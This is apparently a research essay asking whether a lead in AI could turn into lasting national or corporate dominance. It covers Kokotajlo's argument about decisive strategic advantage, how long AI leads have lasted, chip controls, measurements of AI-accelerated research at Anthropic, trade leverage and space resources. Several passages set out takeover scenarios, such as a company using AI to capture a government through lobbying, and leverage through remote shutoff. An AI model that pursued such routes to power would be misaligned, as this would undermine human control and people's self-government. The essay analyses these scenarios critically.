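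David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it was too small. He says it had about a third of the American population, so it would have needed three times the income per person. Ding replies that Japan had about half the American population and came close anyway, with GDP per person peaking in the early 1990s at around 85 percent of the American level and total GDP at 71 percent.

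The 85 percent and 71 percent figures can't come from the same measure. With half the people and 85 percent of the income per person, Japan would have had a little over 40 percent of US output. The 71 percent presumably reflects market exchange rates when the yen was extremely strong. Measured at purchasing power parity, Japan's output never came close to that of the United States, so Kang's point about size holds even though his population figures are wrong.

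Japan's stagnation has at least three explanations. Ding attributes it to the slow spread of computers. Frey puts more weight on competition policy, since American antitrust law forced IBM to sell its software separately and broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, while Japan tolerated cartels. Kang points to Japan's smaller population and complacent political culture. All three could be partly right, but we can't determine how much each factor contributed from one country's history.

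In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding says he is explaining only how technology contributed to Britain's economic leadership, not everything that made Britain a great power. His cases are about which countries led. None of those countries came to dominate the others, and the book's argument doesn't require them to.

### Thirty years in three

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argues that people shouldn't be reassured by the forecast that the AI transition will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He attributes this forecast to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Many people found it reassuring because no country took over the world during the Industrial Revolution.

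He borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He claims that if we rated countries by their ability to make war, the strongest country would several times in the past 300 years have been at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best wooden fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. By this reasoning, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

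Kokotajlo's scenario ends with a leader six months ahead, which he equates with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. By his own standard, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

#### Would copying speed up too?

The argument requires the leader's research to speed up more than rivals' copying. Kokotajlo expects this because spies and leakers would still be people working at human speed, and because investors would still let an AI company go for years without a profit, so it could keep its inventions to itself. He cites the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union needed four more years to build despite having spies inside the American project.

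To test the premise with the same example, suppose a follower would need four years to copy the leader at the normal pace.

| Speed of progress | Speed of copying | Follower's delay | Worth in industrial-era years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 5 months | 4 |
| 10 times | unchanged | 4 years | 40 |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5 months | 40 |
| 100 times | 50 times | 1 month | 8 |

If a follower would normally need four years to copy the leader, the lead becomes equivalent to 30 years of normal progress only if progress speeds up at least 7.5 times as much as copying does. If the follower would normally need six months, progress has to speed up at least 60 times as much. The forecast of a transition "10 to 100 times faster" doesn't specify this ratio, so we can't calculate the size of the lead from it.

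Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in its original form. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains the mistake about leads in time that his motorway comparison illustrates. He concludes that, for a project making only a small share of the world's discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it, and suggests that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start might manage to.

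#### Would factories and armies keep up?

Kokotajlo imagines sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910 with its tanks already built. An AI project 30 years ahead in ideas would still have to build its equipment. Davidson roughly estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. A leader that started doubling 0.3 years before its rivals would have only 23 percent more factories and robots, while one that started three years earlier would have eight times as many. At the long end of Kokotajlo's range, the leader could plausibly win a war by having more equipment. At the short end, it would need weapons so much better that numbers hardly mattered, and it would have to produce them within months.

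Even an army that already exists can run short of supplies. In the discussion of the essay, one critic argued that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because Europe in 1910 couldn't produce enough petrol or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have conquered Western Europe first and used its industry, or spent a year or two adapting its own. The critic also mentioned Afghanistan, where American forces suffered a political defeat against opponents whose serious weapons mostly dated from the 1980s. Kokotajlo accepted the example but wasn't sure what it implied for AGI.

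A breakthrough can even reduce the leader's advantage. The British battleship Dreadnought, launched in 1906, made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own large fleet. Germany began building dreadnoughts the following year, and Britain's older ships counted for much less in this new race.

#### Conquest or growth?

The Elo ratings measure the ability to win wars, and nearly all of the essay's examples are of conquest. Even if the argument were sound, it would show that a leader could take over the world by force. Kokotajlo says a project might choose not to and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, but enforcing a ban on unwilling countries is also coercion. On Pettit's view of freedom, a leader with that much military power would already dominate everyone else, even if it never used that power. Dominance of this kind is quite different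 from an economy outgrowing its rivals by making better goods.

#### Other replies

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But he disagreed about companies. A project with more computing power than everybody else combined would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and at that size it would look more like a coalition of states. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using AI to help it capture the American government through lobbying and activism, rather than going to war with it.

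Other critics thought that a company that kept its inventions to itself would run out of money. In a booming economy, rivals that sold their technology could reinvest the proceeds, and after a few years the secretive company's backers would be poor by comparison. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, but suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, which would make a country a more likely winner than a company. A company could also sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

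He was less convinced that everyone else would unite against the leader. A coalition of many companies and governments would struggle to keep secrets from the leader, and the second to tenth most powerful countries rarely join forces against the first. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. If he is right, no single project would dominate, and the world would look somewhat like it did during the Cold War.

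Another objection is that the figure of 30 years comes from great powers, which were already a large part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year was about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy when Kokotajlo was writing, and would have to double 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo pointed to Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a few hundred men and ruled it within three years. Cortés is a good counterexample to measuring power by income. But he won by war, with the help of tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

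### How AI differs from steam and steel

Past leaders were limited by the size of their populations. In 1950 the United States had only about 6 percent of the world's people. A country with AGI can run as many copies of a trained AI worker as its chips allow. This favours the leader at first, but once a follower also has AGI, it favours whichever country has more hardware.

Software is also easier to steal than industrial capacity. Soviet spies obtained detailed bomb designs, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. An AI model is a file, which a thief with enough chips could start using almost immediately. Followers also benefit from being able to imitate a model they have only seen in use. Kokotajlo argues, however, that one company can guard a secret better than a whole economy can, and Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery at home gives that argument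 some support.

Chips are scarce, and few companies make them. Frey puts Nvidia's share of the market for processors that train AI models at about 92 percent. Scarcity protects a leader that controls the supply, but no country controls all of it. In 1945 the United States made its own steel and machine tools and pumped well over half of the world's oil. Today it needs Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory chips. South Korea became an industrial power only by catching up, and an AI leader would now have to stay on good terms with its firms or replace them.

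Whether followers can catch up could depend most on their own AI. A Japanese engineer who took apart an American radio in 1950 was as clever as the person who designed it. If a follower has no advanced AI, its engineers will be studying the work of something much more capable than they are, a worse position than Japan or Germany was ever in. If its AI is only slightly behind, the follower could copy faster than any country in history.

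Finally, past leaders needed foreign suppliers and customers. Lancashire needed American cotton and Indian customers, and American exporters wanted Europeans with money to spend. A leader whose robots could do all the work would have less reason to trade, and trade is one of the main ways followers learn. This difference clearly favours the leader, but only once it no longer needs other countries' machines and materials.

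### Too few cases

Britain and the United States both failed to turn a large economic lead into dominance. If every such leader had an even chance of succeeding, two failures would still happen a quarter of the time. Similarly, a theory no better than a coin flip would fit all three of Ding's cases one time in eight. These calculations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the cases as independent, when the United States learned its first industrial techniques from Britain. Ding also already knew who had won when he wrote his theory.

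The conclusion also depends on the choice of examples. Cortés and the colonial empires make technological leads look overwhelming, while Afghanistan makes them look weak. A list of every large technological lead, with a count of how many ended in conquest, catch-up or neither, would be better evidence than either side has offered. But even that list would include no country whose economy grew by 18 percent a year for decades, which is the case Davidson's argument is about.

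## How AI leads have behaved so far

AI companies have been overtaking one another for several years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it remained the most capable model for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the research group Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model held first place for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it for just over three months, the longest stay after GPT-4's.

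National leads have been far more stable than company leads. American companies keep overtaking each other, but Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. The best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The seven-week figure doesn't measure how hard it is to catch up. Suppose four equally good companies each release a model every 28 weeks, with the releases evenly spaced. If AI improves steadily, each new model is the best in the world when it appears and loses first place seven weeks later, even though no company ever had to catch up. Some of the 17 changes also came from a company replacing its own model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, or one every three to four months.

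Epoch also compares closed models, which owners keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the period and the skill measured.

| Comparison | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 3 months |
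| The same, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| The same, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| The same, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The last two rows, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggest that a follower can be close to the leader on general tests but well behind on a skill that matters for security.

People who chat with the models barely notice the gap. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, reports chess-style ratings from a website where users vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had 1,503 points, OpenAI 1,481 and DeepSeek 1,424. At those ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent.

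### What a public index can miss

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per AI system. Epoch fits a statistical model that estimates each system's capability and each test's difficulty, with a system's expected result depending on the difference between the two. Epoch can therefore compare two systems that never took the same test, as long as other systems' results connect the tests they did take.

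The index's points have no natural unit. On Globaia's chart, the best score rose from 122 with GPT-4 to 174, roughly 14 points a year. Open-weight models have trailed by 8 points on average since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Nobody knows how much richer 8 points would make a company or a country. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of a capability lead in time, but not in economic output.

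It also leaves out models that outsiders can't test. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could look like steady progress with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that AI companies hold back stronger models for their own research.

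The public lag between two developers is shorter than the real lag only if the leader waits longer than the follower before releasing a model. If the leader waits five months and the follower releases at once, a public lag of four months means a real lag of nine. If both wait five months, the real lag is still four. Developers of open-weight models probably wait less than the leaders, since they attract users by publishing, so they are probably further behind than the table suggests.

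### How followers keep up

Followers learn a lot just from seeing that something works. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek released R1, the first highly capable open reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek also published its training method, so the next follower had less to work out.

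A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation doesn't establish how much the answers helped them. Distillation depends on the leader continuing to sell access to its model.

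Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, much as Samuel Slater took the design of Arkwright's machinery to America. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within a few years it was competing for first place. When Meta fell behind in 2025, it hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals to start a new laboratory.

Open-weight models spread AI capability even to countries that couldn't train their own models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. By August 2026, though, they judged that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If they are right, followers can now compete for the leader's customers.

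A follower that waits also needs less computing power to catch up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a follower that knows the current methods can match last year's best model with about a third of the computing power the leader used.

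### Computing power and access

In an early 2025 Epoch AI survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China about 15 percent. The survey covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so these shares are rough, and they may have changed since. The gap in private investment was even wider. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, it was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China in 2024, although these figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends.

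A fivefold difference in computing power could by itself explain China's lag. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with threefold better methods, that makes training about 13.5 times as effective each year. A follower with the same methods and a fifth of the computing power would then be behind by

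ln 5 / ln 13.5 = 0.62 years

or a little over seven months, which is almost exactly Epoch's average. The close match is partly luck, because a country's total isn't the size of its largest training run. But it means that China could have matched American methods completely and still be seven months behind. If computing power stopped growing in both countries, the same fivefold disadvantage would cost the follower about 18 months.

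A poorer follower may also gain less from copying, because some of the best ideas work only at a scale it can't afford. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which finds that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though people disagree about whether export controls count as coercion. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the rules, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on one of these, the H800, which the US government later banned too. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. It's hard to say how much the controls have slowed China down, because they began before GPT-4 came out and so Epoch's comparison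 contains no period without them.

Even the leader can't always build where it wants. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies can build abroad instead, but then another government has authority over the data centres and their power supply, just as the German government would have over Davidson's factories.

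Leading companies have also begun to restrict access to their strongest systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also censored much of METR's November report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining the speed-up in the company's AI development in detail risked giving others a roadmap. If companies routinely refuse to sell or explain their best AI, followers will lose two of their main ways of learning.

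None of this has made any company large by the standards of national economies. Annualised revenue of $65 billion is about 0.06 percent of world output. Revenue and investment figures show that a few companies dominate the AI business, but they are poor evidence that the United States dominates other countries, especially since investors betting on future profits fund much of the companies' spending.

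### Who uses AI, and for what

The United States has the best AI models, but people in many other countries are more likely to use AI. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 70.1 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in March 2026, as did 63.4 percent in Singapore and 48.6 percent in Norway. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). This fits Jeffrey Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it, although using a chatbot doesn't necessarily make people more productive.

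Microsoft's data on AI use come mainly from Windows computers. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) describes how the company scales these data up, using estimates of how many people own computers and how much they use phones instead. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, the figure counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools, so an engineer who uses AI all day counts the same as a student who tried it once.

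The estimates for China are especially doubtful. An earlier Microsoft ranking, reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), put use at 15.4 percent in China and 26.3 percent in the United States. But official Chinese statistics for 2025, cited by AIport, put China's use at 36.5 percent of the population. China is about 11 percentage points behind the United States by Microsoft's estimate, but about 10 points ahead if the official Chinese figure is right.

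According to Microsoft, AI use rose from 22.9 to 24.7 percent in richer countries and from 13.1 to 14.1 percent in poorer ones in the second half of 2025. The gap widened by 0.8 percentage points because use grew at about the same rate in both groups from different starting levels. The ratio stayed at 1.75, so the richer countries' relative lead did not grow.

The inequality looks much larger in data on how heavily people use one product. In September 2025 Anthropic found that Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference per working-age person. The data cover only Anthropic's customers, and many Nigerians may use cheaper products. Still, the difference resembles Comin and Mestieri's finding that new technologies now reach poor countries quickly, but people there use them much less.

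Companies' productive use of AI is further behind everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. If every firm in the leading country got that gain and no firm elsewhere did, the leader's productivity would rise by only 1.4 percent relative to its followers'.

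### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Leads could start to grow if the best AI helped its owner build the next one faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show whether this is happening, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes better measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to machines instead of people.

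In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of AI's role in its own AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic reported these figures itself, based on its internal records and ratings by its own models.

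Claude leads 26 percent of the research work, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

That finding is out of date. In November METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's wider overall range as 1.3 to 3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant.

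Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models, and that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

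METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's data. It discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust much of the assessment without being able to verify it. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the acceleration.

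Staff estimates are much less reliable. Employees with Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. METR (2026) had earlier criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

#### Could the acceleration feed itself?

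A one-off doubling of speed would be less important than progress that kept accelerating without extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, or how fast training methods improve relative to the growth in research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from better AI
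- the gain in AI capability from better methods

They put the first at about 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5 index points. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over the 16 index points that Claude had gained since February 2025, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent a point. They consider even this too high, and conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

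The newer survey answers come closer to the threshold. Staff reported gains about twice as large with the latest internal model as with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. At the threshold rate of 15 percent a point, gains double in about 4.6 points, so the answers imply a self-sustaining acceleration only if the new model is less than 4.6 points better than Mythos 5. Such answers are unreliable, so this is mainly a reason to measure properly how much gains grow per point.

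A loop that passes the threshold could also stop quickly. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that step's computing needs to zero, training still needs half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI might get much better at research tasks with easily checked answers without getting much better at the work most businesses need. In that case, the company with the best AI would pull ahead on benchmarks long before its country pulled ahead in output.

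#### Would it widen the lead?

METR studied only one company, and that company's rivals want the same acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Followers can also use open-weight models in their own research, so they get some of the benefit a few months late.

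If only the leader accelerated, the usual statistics would be slow to show it. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader starts to progress twice as fast. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the follower makes 12. The follower has then reached the level the leader was at nine and a half months earlier, so its lag on Epoch's measure has grown by only two and a half months. But at its own pace, the follower would need 19 months to reach the leader's current level.

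The 2026 data could fit this pattern. Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag has risen from three months to four, and the lag in cyber capabilities is longer. But the estimates cover different periods and skills, and an increase of one month may be noise.

### From these leads to leads after AGI

The record so far is good evidence that skilled followers can copy AI quickly when its makers sell it, their staff change jobs, and people do most of the research. It also shows that a country can stay in front for years without getting further ahead. China's lag has varied but has never exceeded 14 months.

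We can't tell from this record whether a seven-month lag would still do little harm after AGI. Today, if AI raises productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, a follower seven months behind loses less than 0.3 percent of its output. After AGI, the loss would depend on how fast output doubled, as in Davidson and Kokotajlo's argument about a six-month lead.

Catching up could also get harder if leaders kept their best AI and methods to themselves, as Kokotajlo expects. Anthropic's unreleased models and its censored report are small early examples. But companies still release strong models every few weeks because their competitors do, and Chinese developers still give theirs away. How long these releases continue probably matters more for leads after AGI than whether the current leader is four or seven months ahead.

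## From economic weight to lasting control

A country far ahead in economic output would still face governments with their own laws and armies. The most obvious peaceful way to influence them is to sell them something they can't do without.

### Dependence

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, explained how this works in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but they made up less than 2 percent of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would have deprived Bulgaria of most of its foreign income and barely affected Germany. Bulgaria therefore had good reason to please Germany even if Germany never made a threat.

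On this view, influence depends less on a country's size than on how hard its partners would find it to trade with someone else. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports on a working paper in which Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. When China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, some foreign car plants had to stop production, and the United States lifted some of its own export restrictions to get the minerals flowing again. (Whether export controls count as coercion is disputed, whoever imposes them.)

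The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a country produces output worth 100 without AI, 140 with the leader's AI and 130 with the second-best AI on the market. Losing access to the leader's AI costs it about 7 percent of its output if it can switch to the second-best, and 29 percent if it can't. The leader's leverage comes from the gap between its own AI and the next best, so a close competitor removes most of that leverage.

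*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to connect through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence there. The penalties hurt these firms largely because they needed access to the American-centred financial system.

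Even when a country owns the hub, its government needs suitable laws and institutions at home to monitor other countries through it or cut them off. Farrell and Newman find that the United States can monitor and block the messages banks use to arrange transfers, as long as its allies agree and act with it. On the internet, the United States can gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

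An AI company that served the world from its own data centres would be a hub of the same kind. Its government might be able to find out what foreign firms were designing, and could stop them from using the AI.

#### The permanent periphery

Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), argues that the 193 countries without a frontier AI developer could lose most of their bargaining power. He expects them to keep growing rather than become poor, but goods such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits would buy an ever smaller share of the world economy. Eventually, these countries would have little that the countries leading in AI wanted.

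By his account, the United States has already begun to ration access. The organisations that Anthropic first chose for its Mythos model were all American, and the government intervened when Anthropic wanted to add others. In a later dispute with the company, the government used its export-control powers and effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5. If this account is right, the United States has the legal authority over AI that it lacked over the internet.

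Leicht explicitly assumes that AI progress continues and that American developers get most of the gains. He also has to assume that the second-best AI isn't good enough. That is plausible in cyber defence or financial trading, where a country needs AI as good as its opponent's, but much less plausible for running a hospital or designing a bridge. He thinks Chinese companies are giving up on open-weight models, but several released strong ones in the following months, so the second-best AI is still cheap and easy to get.

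#### Countermeasures

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which countries use trade to make themselves more secure. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economic historian Barry Eichengreen sees the same thing today in countries that stockpile rare earths, favour reliable trading partners and try to make their own semiconductors. Stockpiles would only partly protect a country from an AI cutoff. Its chips and downloaded models would keep working after the leader stopped selling, but it could not stockpile models that had not been built yet.

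Leicht warns against trying to build a complete domestic substitute. Firms that have to use worse domestic AI become less competitive, so the government has to protect them too, and the protection spreads through the economy. South Korea and Taiwan could protect their industries for a while because they were growing faster than the rest of the world, but a country that shielded itself from an AI boom would be growing more slowly.

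Leicht would rather have these countries make themselves hard to replace, as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan already are in chipmaking. Germany and Japan could make the robots and medicines that AI designs. Others could offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the AI that runs there. The United States would lose computing power if it broke the agreement. He concedes that none of these positions would be permanent. A leader with good enough robots could eventually build everything at home. The followers would then lose their leverage, but the leader might also have less reason to control them because it would depend on them less.

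Even Hirschman later had doubts about his theory. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that the dependent country pays much more attention to the relationship than the dominant one does, so it often works harder to escape than the dominant country works to keep it in.

#### How often economic pressure works

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known count of economic sanctions. In their 1990 edition, sanctions contributed to at least partial success in 40 of 115 cases, about a third, although the country imposing them was usually more than ten times the size of its target.

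In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to an outcome without being its only cause. That is a fair point about foreign policy in general, but Pape's stricter test is the relevant one for dominance without force. By his count, economic pressure passed that test in less than 5 percent of all the cases studied, including the failures.

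These figures probably understate what a leader could do. A government that expects sanctions to hurt may give in before anyone imposes them, and these cases aren't counted. Daniel Drezner found that sanctions tend to extract more from allies than from enemies, because enemies worry that a concession now will weaken them in the next dispute. Also, no past sanction has cut off something as valuable as AGI might be. But a leader would have to demand far more than a trade concession to become dominant, and governments resist hardest when their independence is at stake. Whether an embargo counts as coercion is disputed, but Cuba's government has survived an American one since the early 1960s without coming under American control.

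### Owning what is in other countries

A leader could also buy up its rivals' factories, mines and power stations. Ownership would matter much more after AGI, because a larger share of income would go to the owners of machines. Suppose foreigners own half of a country's capital and pay 25 percent tax on their profits. If profits make up 40 percent of national income, the foreign owners keep 15 percent of that income. If AGI raised the profit share to 95 percent, they would keep about 36 percent.

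But the host government sets the tax. If it raised the rate to 75 percent, the foreign owners' share would fall to 12 percent, less than before AGI. The government could also refuse to approve the purchases, or nationalise the factories later.

Governments have often seized foreign-owned assets, even from companies based in much more powerful countries. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted more than 1,500 foreign firms that developing countries expropriated between 1960 and 1976. During the 1970s, oil producers in the Middle East and North Africa took over most of what Western companies owned there, and Western governments did not go to war over it. They had intervened earlier in Iran, which nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951. Britain organised a boycott, and in 1953 helped the United States overthrow the prime minister. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly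 $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so even a nuclear power can lose control of what it owns abroad.

Owners do better when their country can retaliate economically. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the chips Nexperia finished there. European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. The retaliation worked because the carmakers couldn't quickly buy the chips elsewhere.

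An AI leader might not need to retaliate if a government seized its robots, because it could build them to run only with its permission and then switch them off. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan after an invasion. Remote shutoff is the strongest argument that ownership can be enforced without violence, since a seized factory would stop working. People would disagree about whether threatening to use it was coercion, as they do about embargoes. The host would still have the land, the buildings and the ore, and would probably look for another supplier.

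In the discussion of Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo compares American-owned factories in Germany with the mines, railways and plantations that Europeans built on other continents, often through what looked like free trade. Davidson finds the analogy chilling. But the Europeans could usually call on an army when a local ruler wanted to change the terms. Kokotajlo accepts that host countries would get a substantial share of the profits if the AI leader allowed them to tax its factories.

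### Resources nobody owns yet

In Forethought's essay, Davidson argues that a leader could make its advantage last by expanding into space, where there are no host governments. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He says a leader that captured the rest would stay ahead even after other countries had copied all of its technology.

A leader that already produced 90 percent of world output would only need a proportional share of the resources in space to stay dominant. Davidson is more tentative about a leader with only 60 percent. It might get 60 percent of the resources, which would make its position permanent but no stronger. To get more than 90 percent, it would need the first to arrive to be able to take nearly everything, and Davidson doesn't try to settle whether that is true of space.

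Whether a lead in AI could become lasting dominance without force depends partly on how fast industry in space could grow. Suppose two countries of equal size build solar collectors that make more collectors, and the leader starts six months earlier. Both expand at the same rate until they have used all the available sunlight.

| Time for collectors to double | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% |
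| 3 months | 80% |
| 1 month | 98% |

Increasing energy use a billionfold takes about 30 doublings. At one doubling a year, the follower would have decades to catch up, negotiate or interfere, but at one a month, the expansion would be over in two and a half years. Space therefore becomes a winner-takes-all contest only if growth is very fast or the lead is much longer.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, leaves space free for every country to use. It forbids national appropriation by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Taking 90 percent of the sun's energy and excluding everyone else appears to be what the treaty prohibits. But the treaty leaves a gap for extracted resources. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract from asteroids, and several other countries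 have passed similar laws. These countries read the treaty as allowing a company to own ore without its country owning the asteroid. Nobody has settled whether the same reasoning applies to sunlight. The treaty also has no enforcement body, and a country can leave it with one year's notice.

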